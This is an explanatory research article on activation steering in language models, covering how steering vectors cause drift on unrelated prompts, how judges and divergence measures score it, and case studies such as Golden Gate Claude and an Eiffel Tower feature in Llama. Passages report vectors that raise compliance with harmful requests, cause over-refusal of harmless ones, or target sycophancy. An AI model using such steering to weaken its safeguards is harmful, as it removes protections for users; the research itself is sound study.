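# Off-target drift: what steering vectors do to prompts unrelated to their concept

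## What is activation steering, and what counts as drift on an unrelated prompt?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by adding a vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Researchers build this steering vector to represent one concept or behaviour, called the target concept, which may be a topic such as the Eiffel Tower, a mood such as joy or a habit such as refusing requests. A few hundred example texts are usually enough to build the vector, and the operator can adjust its strength.

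Unconditional steering, the usual form, adds the vector whatever the prompt is about. A cooking vector is applied just as strongly when a user asks how to tidy a closet as when a user asks for a recipe. The closet question is an unrelated prompt because its proper answer does not involve the target concept. Off-target drift is any change that steering causes in answers to such prompts. It may be a stray mention of food, a shift in tone or length, or, with a refusal vector, the rejection of a harmless request (over-refusal). Conditional steering is meant to avoid this drift by switching or scaling the vector according to the input.

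### The intervention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part computes an update from a copy of its input rescaled to a standard size, then adds the update to the original input. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, the program draws the next token from them, and the process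 repeats.

Steering intervenes at one layer of the stack. If h is the residual stream at some token position, the program replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient, the number that sets how strongly the model is steered. The layers above then process h′ like any other activation. Because those layers only add to the stream, the term αv also travels on to the output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits accordingly, as a function of the original stream, plus αv, plus a remainder for whatever the later layers make of the push.

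Researchers differ on which positions to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the same vector at every position of the prompt, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it at every prompt token and every generated token. Neither formula contains a term for what the prompt is about.

### Where the vector comes from

The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, run both sets through the model, record the residual stream at the chosen layer, and average it within each set. The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋, the mean with the concept minus the mean without it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 texts on each side and had an instruction-tuned model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, write the positive ones. For the negative side, they tried both texts on the opposite or negated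 concept and text that the model to be steered produces from an empty prompt.

The choice of negatives matters for drift because any other average difference between the two sets also ends up in v. The instructions for the positive texts in that study asked for a definition followed by simple first-person sentences. A joy vector computed against free-running text would therefore contain some first-person chattiness as well as joy. Most of that chattiness should cancel if the negatives are texts on the opposite concept written from the same template.

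The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active components from a large dictionary. These components are called SAE features. Many are interpretable, and each has a direction in activation space (a column of the SAE's decoder matrix) that can serve as v. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration from 2024, steered a model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features come without labels, so someone has to name each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the passages that activated it most were plainly about the tower. Yet the tokens that the same feature promotes most directly in the output included "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage". A label based on the texts that activate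 a feature may therefore not describe what adding its direction does to the output.

### A push of fixed size

Suppose the activation at some token has length (norm) 20, and v has length 1 and is orthogonal to it, so the activation has no component along the concept. With α = 10, the new activation's length is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides 20 and 10, which is √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4. Its direction differs from the old one by arctan(10/20) ≈ 27 degrees. The next layer's normalisation removes the extra length but keeps the change in direction. In the new direction, the old content has a weight of 0.89 and the concept's weight has risen from 0 to 0.45. The program adds the same 10 units at every token, whether the question is about soup or closets.

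Numbers of this size occur in practice. In Louapre's experiment, coefficients below 5 had almost no visible effect. Visible changes began at 7 to 9, roughly half the typical length of an activation at that layer. The best-scoring coefficient, 8.5, was nearly twice the highest value that the Eiffel Tower feature had reached on any text in its training data (4.77), and it was applied even to an unrelated question about starting a business.

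Coefficients from different papers are rarely comparable because α is hard to interpret without the lengths of v and h. Taimeskhanov and colleagues examine raw vectors at α = 200 and normalised vectors of the same kind at α = 2000. Ong and colleagues use unit vectors and a factor that adjusts for differences between layers. Their usable ranges still differ more than tenfold between models, with a limit of 0.06 in either direction on Gemma-3-4B and a range of 0.3 to 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

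### Intended effect, drift and broken text

An operator might steer a model with a cooking vector so that it brings up home cooking where relevant. If a user asks what to do on a rainy Sunday and the model suggests baking bread, the steering has had its intended effect.

Another user asks how to tidy a closet, and the model replies, "Line up your shirts by colour, like jars on a spice rack." The advice is usable, but the spice rack is irrelevant to the question. This is concept bleed, drift in which the target concept appears in an answer where it does not belong. With stronger steering, the reply might ignore the closet and say, "Brown the onions slowly, then add the stock." Concept bleed becomes topic hijacking when the answer is about the concept instead of the question.

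Drift can also occur without any mention of the concept. The model's answer to the closet question might never refer to food but still use terse, numbered steps, like a recipe, instead of the two friendly paragraphs it would have written without steering.

General degradation is different from drift. It produces incoherent text, such as "the closet the pan pan pan pan", that would be just as useless in reply to a question about pans.

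Studies often fail to distinguish these outcomes, partly because they tend to occur together. Across Louapre's sweep of coefficients, the scores for following the instruction and for fluency had a correlation of 0.80. But when he lowered the sampling temperature and penalised repeated tokens, fluency improved while the mentions of the tower remained. Ong and colleagues separate the two in advance by looking for the widest range of coefficients, for each vector, at which every sampled answer passes a degeneration test. An answer passes if its perplexity (how improbable the text is under the unsteered model) rises by at most 20% and at least 0.3 of its content is unique. Changes within that range are hard to attribute to broken text. However, the test may also remove fluent answers that the concept has thoroughly taken over, since these would be improbable under the unsteered model too.

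Other papers divide the subject differently. Ong and colleagues define a side effect as any change in a behaviour other than the steered one, on any prompt. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish efficacy, whether steering alters the target property, from specificity, whether it alters only that property. Their "general specificity", the preservation of fluency and unrelated abilities, covers part of off-target drift and all of general degradation.

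### What the measures capture and miss

Most studies score steered answers with an LLM judge, a second language model that rates each answer. Wu, Arora and colleagues set the common pattern in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods. The judge gives separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. They found that a single combined question did not work because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. Without a separate fluency rating, strings of concept-related fragments could be counted as successful steering.

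Applied to the invented cooking answers, the three ratings would come out roughly as follows.

| Prompt | Steered answer | Outcome | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy Sunday | Suggests baking bread | Intended effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Closet | Shirts "like jars on a spice rack" | Concept bleed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closet | Onions and stock | Topic hijacking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
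| Closet | Good advice in clipped steps | Drift without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Closet | "the pan pan pan pan" | General degradation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The clipped answer gets the same ratings as the unsteered answer would, so these three scores cannot detect a change in style. Detecting one requires other measures, such as a word count or a judge with a rubric for tone.

The usual summary of the three ratings is also misleading here. *AxBench* takes their harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which is zero if any rating is zero. The bleeding answer then scores 1.5 out of 2, and a faultless answer that keeps to closets scores 0. This is sensible when the aim is to test whether a vector can force a concept into any text. Goyal and Daumé point out that *AxBench* aims for the concept to appear "even if the output is not related to the question", and therefore has no clear measure of specificity.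 To measure drift, one has to separate the ratings and count concept presence on unrelated prompts as a fault.

Small differences in the rubric also matter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) prompts its judge to look for the concept regardless of grammar or coherence, so incoherent text can still score as containing the concept. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) tells its fluency judge that a token limit may cut answers off mid-sentence and that this is not a defect. Without that warning, a judge could mistake every long answer for a damaged one.

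Judges are costly and coarse, but two quantities from probability theory can measure drift without them. The first, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for the next token after the same text. If p′(z) and p(z) are the steered and unsteered probabilities of token z, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p′(z) · log(p′(z)/p(z)). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it detects changes of any kind, including changes of manner, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose that after "Start by sorting your" the unsteered model gives "shirts" a probability of 0.9 and "spices" 0.1, and that steering shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.31 (in natural-log units). It would also be 0.31 if the second word were "jumpers", although the shift towards "spices" is concept bleed and the shift towards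 "jumpers" is harmless.

Louapre tracked a related measure he calls surprise, the average negative log probability of the steered answer under the unsteered model. It corresponds to the cross-entropy term of the KL divergence. Surprise had a correlation of 0.57 with concept presence and −0.67 with fluency, so a high value may mean that the answer mentions the tower, that it has lost fluency, or both.

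Cross-entropy on ordinary text measures how well the steered model predicts text it did not write. Taimeskhanov and colleagues took a million tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and measured how much less probability the model gave to the actual next words when steered. This measure of damage is broad and repeatable, and it needs no judge. But an average over a million tokens can hide a few answers that the concept takes over, and it mixes passages about the concept with unrelated ones. The test also supplies the correct text at every step, so the steered model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when it answers a user.

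Simple counts are of limited help. In Louapre's data, the share of repeated three-word sequences rose as fluency fell (a correlation of −0.90). The presence of the word "eiffel" correlated only loosely with the judge's concept rating (0.45), since an answer can describe a large metal structure in Paris without naming it.

### When the judge is wrong

An appendix to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* describes a judging error that is directly relevant to drift. The paper steered Gemma 3 1B towards the concept "evil" and used a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, to label each output 1 if evil was present and 0 if it was not. The share of positive labels was expected to climb smoothly with the steering coefficient, but it rose early, dipped and rose again. The outputs behind the early rise contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted as evil. The judge's prompt encouraged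 this error by saying that any word linked to the concept was enough, even in a sentence that made no sense.

They then wrote a stricter prompt that listed near misses to score as 0, such as sorrow, tears, regret and winter, and allowed a 1 only where malicious harm or cruelty was the dominant meaning. The early spike shrank substantially.

A permissive judge can thus score text as concept bleed when it is only gloomy. The gloom is still drift if the original prompt gave no cause for it, but the stricter judging prompt misses it because it scores both sadness and gibberish as 0. Changing the judge model might not have exposed the problem. In the same appendix's comparison of four judges, the instruction-tuned ones produce similar curves, and they include Gemma 3 12B, which made the error.

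Agreement between judges is little evidence that they agree with people. Ong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 between their main judge and a judge from another model family. The main judge's correlation with one human rater, an author who did not see its scores, ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across fifteen behaviours and passed their own threshold of 0.70 on only four. Absolute scores are even less reliable. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reran the *AxBench* set-up for SAE features and obtained higher scores than the original, which it attributes to a different sample of instructions or to instability in the judge. A difference of a few tenths between two papers' scores is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

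### The controls that a drift claim needs

Measuring drift first requires running the unsteered model on the same prompts, because some models bring up food without being asked and answers to the same prompt vary between samples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports every side effect as a change from the unsteered model's score, and Ong and colleagues draw four samples per prompt at each coefficient to average out chance. Comparing steering with another method does not replace this baseline. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports a mean topical relevance of 44.0 for steered answers, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines, and a coherence of 49.3 against about 88. The prompted models were also instructed to show a trait, so these figures don't show how far either method departs from the model's default behavior.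 Because relevance and coherence fell together, some of the lost relevance may just be due to incoherent text.

A drift claim also requires a comparison with a random vector of equal size. Any large push moves activations away from the values seen in training, and answers may change for that reason alone. Only the drift beyond what a random push causes can be attributed to the concept. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25, even though their random push was 7.5 times the calibrated coefficient. However, this check covered only six cells and one seed. Yang and colleagues build their control by shuffling the training examples before taking the difference of means, which removes the concept but keeps the method the same. Because two shuffled halves have nearly the same mean,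 the resulting vector tends to be short and must be scaled to the length of the real one for a fair comparison.

Finally, evaluators have to check that the prompts are unrelated to the concept. Many evaluations use AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 general instructions, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) draws 20 of them at random for each feature. Nearly all such prompts will be unrelated to the Eiffel Tower, but many may be related to cooking or helpfulness. A quick check is to score the unsteered answers. On an unrelated prompt, Louapre expects a concept rating of 0, with instruction following and fluency near 2. A related prompt can still pass this check. For example, an unsteered answer about a day in Paris might leave out the tower, but a steered answer that included it would hardly count as drift.

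Unrelated prompts are even harder to identify when a vector controls the manner of an answer. Every answer has some length and tone, so no prompt is strictly unrelated to brevity. Ong and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changes in other behaviours as side effects. On Gemma-3-4B, their vector for minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points, which counts as a side effect. If the same vector shortens an answer that needed to be long, that counts as an intended effect.

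## Why does a steering vector act on a prompt that has nothing to do with it?

The simplest explanation needs only the last step of the model. Suppose the program adds αv to the final activation h, and ignore the rescaling that normally follows. The model multiplies the result by its output matrix W to get the logits:

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The first term on the right depends on the prompt, but the second contains only the coefficient, the steering vector and the matrix, so it is the same for every prompt. A cooking vector that raises the logit of "oven" by 3 in an answer about soup would also raise it by 3 in an answer about closets.

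### A constant shift with unequal effects

In a softmax, adding a constant to a token's logit multiplies its odds by a constant, where the odds are the probability p divided by 1 − p. If the logit of "oven" rises by 3 and nothing else changes, its odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. How much its probability changes depends on its starting probability, which depends on the prompt.

| Probability without steering | Probability with steering | At least one in 100 tokens, without | At least one in 100 tokens, with |
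|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 10% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last two columns treat the tokens as independent draws. In the middle row, "oven" is unlikely at any given position, but most answers of 100 tokens will contain it. The same applies to a group of words if the vector raises them all equally. Fifty cooking words with a probability of 0.00002 each have a combined probability of 0.001. An unrelated prompt therefore keeps the concept out of an answer only if it makes the concept's vocabulary as a whole very improbable. The decoding method also matters, since a program that always picks the most probable token would never pick a word with a probability of 0.02.

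Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the same form in a simplified model of training. Steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. M(z) depends on the texts used to build the vector, not on the prompt.

Steering the last layer of a real model comes close to this picture. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, instead of taking a difference of means. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector pointed most strongly towards the token "To". They added this vector at every position, but it raised the probability of "To" mainly at the first generated token, where an answer can plausibly begin with that word. Appending "To" to each prompt instead recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy. In Llama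 3.1 8B the corresponding token was "Step", and with greedy decoding the appended word worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which cannot be limited to the start of the answer, also disturbed the later steps.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from single tokens to whole concepts. They treat steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, which shifts the log-odds of that concept by a constant whatever the input. The prompt supplies evidence, and its effect on the log-odds adds to that of steering. A vector for happiness should therefore make answers happier even when the input is not happy.

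Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on yes/no questions about five personas, such as a psychopathic one, with up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt. It predicted the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. However, they fitted averages over many questions, all of which concerned the persona. The result supports a shift that is constant on average as the number of examples grows, but it does not show that each prompt receives the same shift, and it does not test unrelated prompts. The linear relation also broke down at large coefficients.

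### How one intrusion feeds the next

Once the model has written "oven" in an answer about closets, it predicts the next token from text that includes "oven", which is evidence that the text is about cooking. Suppose this raises the unsteered probability of another cooking word from 0.001 to 0.05. The model would still nearly always return to closets without steering, but steering raises the probability of a second cooking word from 0.05 to 0.51.

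If the first other word ends a run of cooking words, the expected number of further cooking words is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the next word is a cooking word. If p is 0.05 without steering, the expected number is 0.05 without steering and 1.06 with it. Steering therefore makes the first intrusion about 20 times as likely at each token and the expected continuation 20 times as long. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real sentences space out their topic words, but they show why the rate of first intrusions understates how much of an answer the concept may occupy.

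### What later layers do to the push

Most researchers steer well below the last layer, so the layers above transform the vector before it reaches the output. Sinii and colleagues measured this by comparing each token's activations with and without steering at every later layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer after the injection, the change at a single token had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the mean change over the dataset. The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the output.

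In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions have a cosine near 0, so a value of 0.3 is clear evidence that steering moves tokens in a shared direction. But that direction accounts for only about a tenth of the squared length of a typical token's change, and the rest varies with the token and its context. The constant shift may therefore be only a small part of what steering does in the middle layers.

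Normalisation makes the shift uneven in another way, because tokens with short activations are steered harder. The push of length 10 that turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees turns one of length 40 by only 14. Rescaling also weakens the original content. For the activation of length 20, if the push comes just before the final normalisation, every original difference between logits shrinks to 0.89 of its value. This is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature by 12%, and it roughly doubles the odds of a word that started at 0.001, even if the vector has no connection with that word. Any large push should therefore cause some drift.

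The vector can also act through attention. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of "value" vectors from that position and the earlier ones. If the program adds v at all of these positions, every value vector contains the same extra term (normalisation aside). The weights sum to 1, so the average contains that term in full, whichever tokens the head attends to. A head that attends only to the word "closet" can therefore still pass on the cooking vector. Sinii and colleagues found a case of this in the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where feeding the steering vector into the value path of one head was enough to restore the full gain in accuracy. Changing any single head's attention pattern had little effect.

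Steering can accumulate in the layers above the steered layer, where attention draws on steered activations from earlier positions. It does not accumulate at the steered layer, and the layers below never receive the vector, only the tokens that the model has already generated under its influence. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue that small changes can compound in this way across layers and tokens until the model is "oversteered". They propose altering the stored attention keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. They offer the compounding as an intuition, and their experiments compare accuracy on reasoning benchmarks instead of measuring how the effect of steering grows.

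### Vectors that carry more than their concept

A real steering vector for cooking contains more than cooking, because a difference of means keeps every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the sets differ in topic, length and format, then v = v_topic + v_length + v_format. The program adds all three parts on every prompt, and the logit shift splits into the same parts. The numbered steps in an answer about closets may come from v_format.

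The format of the examples used to build a steering vector seems to affect the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so at least some of what distinguishes them is unnecessary for the behaviour. Braun draws a different conclusion, that a single straight direction is too simple a description of many behaviours. Both explanations may hold, and in either case knowing which behaviour a vector is meant to produce is not enough to determine the vector.

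Steering vectors sometimes mix concepts because the concepts themselves are related. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also raised or lowered its estimate of anger in a story, which a linear classifier read from the model's activations. Sad stories often contain anger, so cleaner examples might not separate the two. SAE features can have similar side effects. In a 2024 Anthropic study, steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

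In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector brings the same concept into answers to different instructions. They made one vector from biomedical questions and answers (PubMedQA) minus general instructions and answers (Alpaca), and another from unsafe minus safe replies. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at two layers each, on 128 general instructions from AlpacaEval. For each instruction, an LLM judge compared the steered answers with the unsteered one and named the most prominent concept that steering had introduced. They measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between the text embeddings of these names.

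The biomedical vector scored only 0.14 to 0.21. On one layer of Qwen, the judge named "mouse model" most often, but for just four of the 128 instructions. Other concepts included "cat immune response", "pearl biogenesis" and "heavy traffic fuel consumption increase". These labels suggest that the answers combined each instruction's subject with biomedical vocabulary.

To separate the features mixed together in a steering vector, Hiramatsu and colleagues matched each positive activation with a similar negative one, took the difference, and trained a small SAE with 16 components on these differences. They kept the components that had a clear and relevant effect. For the biomedical vector on that layer of Qwen, these were cell signalling, medical treatment, disease, and the framing of any topic in terms of studies and findings. The last is a writing style, which the contrast with general instructions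 had captured along with the subject. Steering with the separate components gave average consistency scores of 0.33 to 0.46.

These scores depend on more than the vector's purity. Even a perfectly pure vector would produce different visible concepts on different prompts, because the rest of the sentence depends on the prompt. Differences in wording also lower the score, as when the judge wrote "mouse model" for one answer and "mice models" for another. The selection step also favoured components with consistent effects. When the team put randomly chosen differences through the same selection, those that passed beat the difference of means in five of the seven settings where any passed. The SAE components still beat the random ones in six of those seven, so selection explains part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

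A second experiment gives stronger evidence of a mixture because it removes one component and measures the effect. Some components of the "unsafe" vector made the model describe a request as illegal or withhold details. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests where a higher score means more compliance, the full unsafe vector left the score at or below the unsteered level in three of four settings. In the fourth, the earlier Qwen layer, it raised the score from 0.02 to 0.06, and removing a rejection component raised the score further, to 0.35. The gain from removal was much smaller on the earlier Llama layer (from 0.01 to 0.08) and slight or absent on the later layer of both models.

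The same components directly affect unrelated prompts. The judge had inferred their meaning from answers to general instructions, one of which described its subject as "highly illegal and strictly regulated". A vector meant to make a model less cautious can therefore contain a component that makes it more cautious, including on harmless questions.

The number of ingredients in a vector depends on the method used to find them. Increasing the number of SAE components from 16 to 128 raised the number that passed selection for the unsafe vector on one layer from 7 to 33, each with a narrower meaning. The coefficients were also extreme, making the added vector 0.6 to 1.2 times as long as an average activation, and some steered answers were gibberish. With weaker steering, fewer of the ingredients might be visible in an answer.

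### The concept or the disturbance

A random vector of equal size is the usual check on whether drift belongs to the concept, but size can mean two things here. Two vectors of equal length may change the output by very different amounts, because the layers above respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. For small pushes, the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered outputs is approximately

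½c²vᵀFv

where c is the coefficient and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore compared directions at equal divergence instead of equal length. They used 128 pairs of examples to build a vector in Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For this vector and each control, they chose the coefficient that produced a divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. They then measured how far each direction moved the model's preference between the truthful and the sycophantic answer.

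The real vector moved this preference by 4.23 logits on average, and 320 random directions moved it by 1.12, or 26.5% as much. None of the random directions matched the real vector, and reversing the real vector gave −3.90. The direction therefore matters greatly, although directions unrelated to the concept produce about a quarter of the effect. The real vector and its reverse have nearly opposite effects, so this quarter is not simply a constant shift that every added vector causes.

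These figures measure the intended effect, since the experimenters equalised the drift on neutral prompts. A random direction with a suitable coefficient can produce the same KL divergence as a steering vector, so general drift measured this way is not evidence that a direction represents a concept. The figures do not show whether random directions would bring a particular topic into unrelated answers. The random directions that Ong and colleagues tested barely changed their judge's scores for specific behaviours, which suggests that recognisable side effects depend on direction much more than KL divergence does.

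*SteerCheck* also includes a sign-randomised control, which is meant to be stricter. Each pair of examples gives one difference vector, and the real steering vector is the average of these differences. For the control, Luo and colleagues reversed each difference with 50% probability before averaging. This should remove the concept while preserving everything else about how the vector was made. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the real one, which narrowly failed the test (an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01).

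Many of the sign-randomised vectors still contained the concept, so their results don't show that vectors without it work equally well. If all 128 differences were identical, random signs would leave a few more pluses than minuses, or the reverse, and the average would be a short vector along the original line. Scaling it back up would recover the original vector or its exact opposite. Real differences agree only partly, so the same thing happens to a lesser degree, and adding more pairs does not fix this. A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

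The test therefore shows that the real vector did not clearly outperform vectors made from the same pairs with random signs, provided that the signs would be interchangeable if the concept had no effect. It does not show that the effect is unrelated to the concept. The shuffled vectors that Yang and colleagues use as a control for side effects may also retain part of the concept, in which case subtracting their drift would understate the concept's role.

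In a pool of the random vectors, the sign-randomised vectors and a third set drawn from the main directions of variation in the activations, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector achieved 73% of its effect. About 91% of such a direction's squared length is orthogonal to the real vector. A vector can therefore steer well while containing a lot of other material, so success on the target is poor evidence that the vector is pure. This comparison was made after the main test, on one behaviour and one layer, and the three sets differ in more than their alignment with the real vector.

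The anti-sycophancy vectors also affected prompts where their concept did not apply. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. A vector against sycophancy should change nothing when the user is right. They scored two models in two ways, and in all four combinations steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. The vectors seem to have contained some general opposition to the user, which would have looked like success in a test with only mistaken users. Three people also rated the models' written answers, and there steering did not make either model state the correct fact less often to users who were right.

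## When does the steered topic take over an unrelated answer?

For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into most of its answers. According to Anthropic, when asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

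All three answers do what the user asked. An answer to an open request can mention the bridge and still be correct, which is harder when the question has a definite answer. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic reports that the steered model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form. Claude normally replies that it is an AI model and has no physical form. Sometimes the steered model broke off and started again, as in an answer about apple pie quoted in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*.

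### How Anthropic amplified the bridge

The demonstration is based on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One of these features was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures.

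To steer with a feature, they clamped it, which means holding its activation at a fixed value c at every token of every input. If f is the feature's own activation at some token and d is its direction, scaled to length 1, clamping replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + (c − f)d

Clamping adds the most of the vector d on text unrelated to the bridge, where f is normally 0 and clamping is the same as adding d with coefficient c. When the text is about the bridge, f is positive, so the program adds less.

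The model began to identify as the bridge when c was 10 times the highest activation in the SAE's training data. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the value used in the public version. Clamping a different feature, for transit infrastructure, at 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Clamping features at around 100 times their maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

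*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge at very high activations, but points out that, by Anthropic's own relevance ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The features with the closest directions include ones for Alcatraz and the Golden State Warriors, a local basketball team, so steering towards the bridge also steers partly towards these. An early sign of takeover may therefore be references to San Francisco in general, which a judge looking only for the bridge would miss.

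### An Eiffel Tower in Llama

Anthropic published examples from its demonstration but no scores. Louapre tried to reproduce it using the Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He varied the steering coefficient from 0 to about 14 on 50 AlpacaEval instructions, with answers of up to 256 tokens. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rated each answer on the three *AxBench* criteria.

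| Coefficient | Concept | Instruction and fluency | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 0 | Close to 2 | Like those of the unsteered model |
| 5 to 10 | Rises | Fall abruptly | The tower appears in answers to unrelated instructions |
| Above 10 | Falls again | Fall towards 0 | Repeated fragments, such as "E E E E E" |

The sharpest change came at coefficients of 7 to 9, compared with a typical activation length of about 15. At 8.5, the setting with the best harmonic mean, the average ratings were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. Fluency had fallen halfway down the scale before the concept score reached 1. This small model had no setting at which its average answer was both fluent and about the tower, whereas Golden Gate Claude wrote fluently about its bridge on nearly any question.

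Louapre then tested the 8.5 setting on 400 other AlpacaEval instructions, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Each answer was rated 0, 1 or 2 on three measures, and the averages were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings averaged 0.44. Because that mean is 0 when any rating is 0 and at least 1 otherwise, at least 56% of the answers had no tower, ignored the instruction or were not fluent. The averages therefore don't come from moderate ratings spread evenly across the answers.

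The concept score may have been higher than in the sweep because the answers could be longer. If the tower has a 0.2% chance of appearing at each token, it appears in 40% of 256-token answers and 64% of 512-token answers. Longer answers are also more likely to become repetitive, which would explain the lower fluency. However, the instructions were also different, and averages over 50 prompts are noisy.

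The concept scores probably understate how far the topic spread. Louapre found the judge's scoring harsh and literal, since it sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the tower.

Other features show the same collapse at high coefficients. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which also steers with SAE features, reports that answer quality rose and then fell as steering strength increased. Above a coefficient of 100, the model switched languages or repeated itself incoherently. This evidence is thin, since it comes from ten evaluation prompts and three illustrative cases. The coefficient is also not on the same scale as the one used for the tower feature.

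### Does a constant shift explain the takeover?

In the simplest account of steering, the vector adds the same amount to the concept's logits on every prompt. The Eiffel Tower results partly fit this account.

Even without a threshold inside the model, a constant shift in the logits can have little visible effect at low coefficients and then a sudden, large one. Suppose words connected with the tower have a combined probability of 0.00002 at each token, and steering adds 0.62 to their logits per unit of the coefficient. In answers of 256 tokens, the tower would appear in 0.5% of unsteered answers, 11% at a coefficient of 5, and 92% at 10. The logits rise linearly, but most of the visible change falls between 5 and 10. Because 0.62 was chosen to fit that range, the calculation shows only that a constant shift could have this effect.

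However, the vector's direct effect on the output is too small to produce such a shift. Even the tokens the feature promotes most directly, such as "lump", gain only 0.07 per unit of the coefficient, about a ninth of what the example needs. At a coefficient of 8.5, that would not even double a token's odds. The model's final rescaling could enlarge these gains, but if it enlarged them all equally, "lump" would still gain more than "Eiffel", which is not among the ten tokens listed. Most of the shift toward talking about the tower must therefore come from how the later layers process this direction.

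Similarly, research by Anthropic's interpretability team on its Transformer Circuits Thread found that two features that both seemed to represent "green" promoted and suppressed completely different features later in the model, which helped to explain their different effects on behaviour. Information about these later features also modestly improved a language model's predictions of which of several features would have a steering effect on a given prompt.

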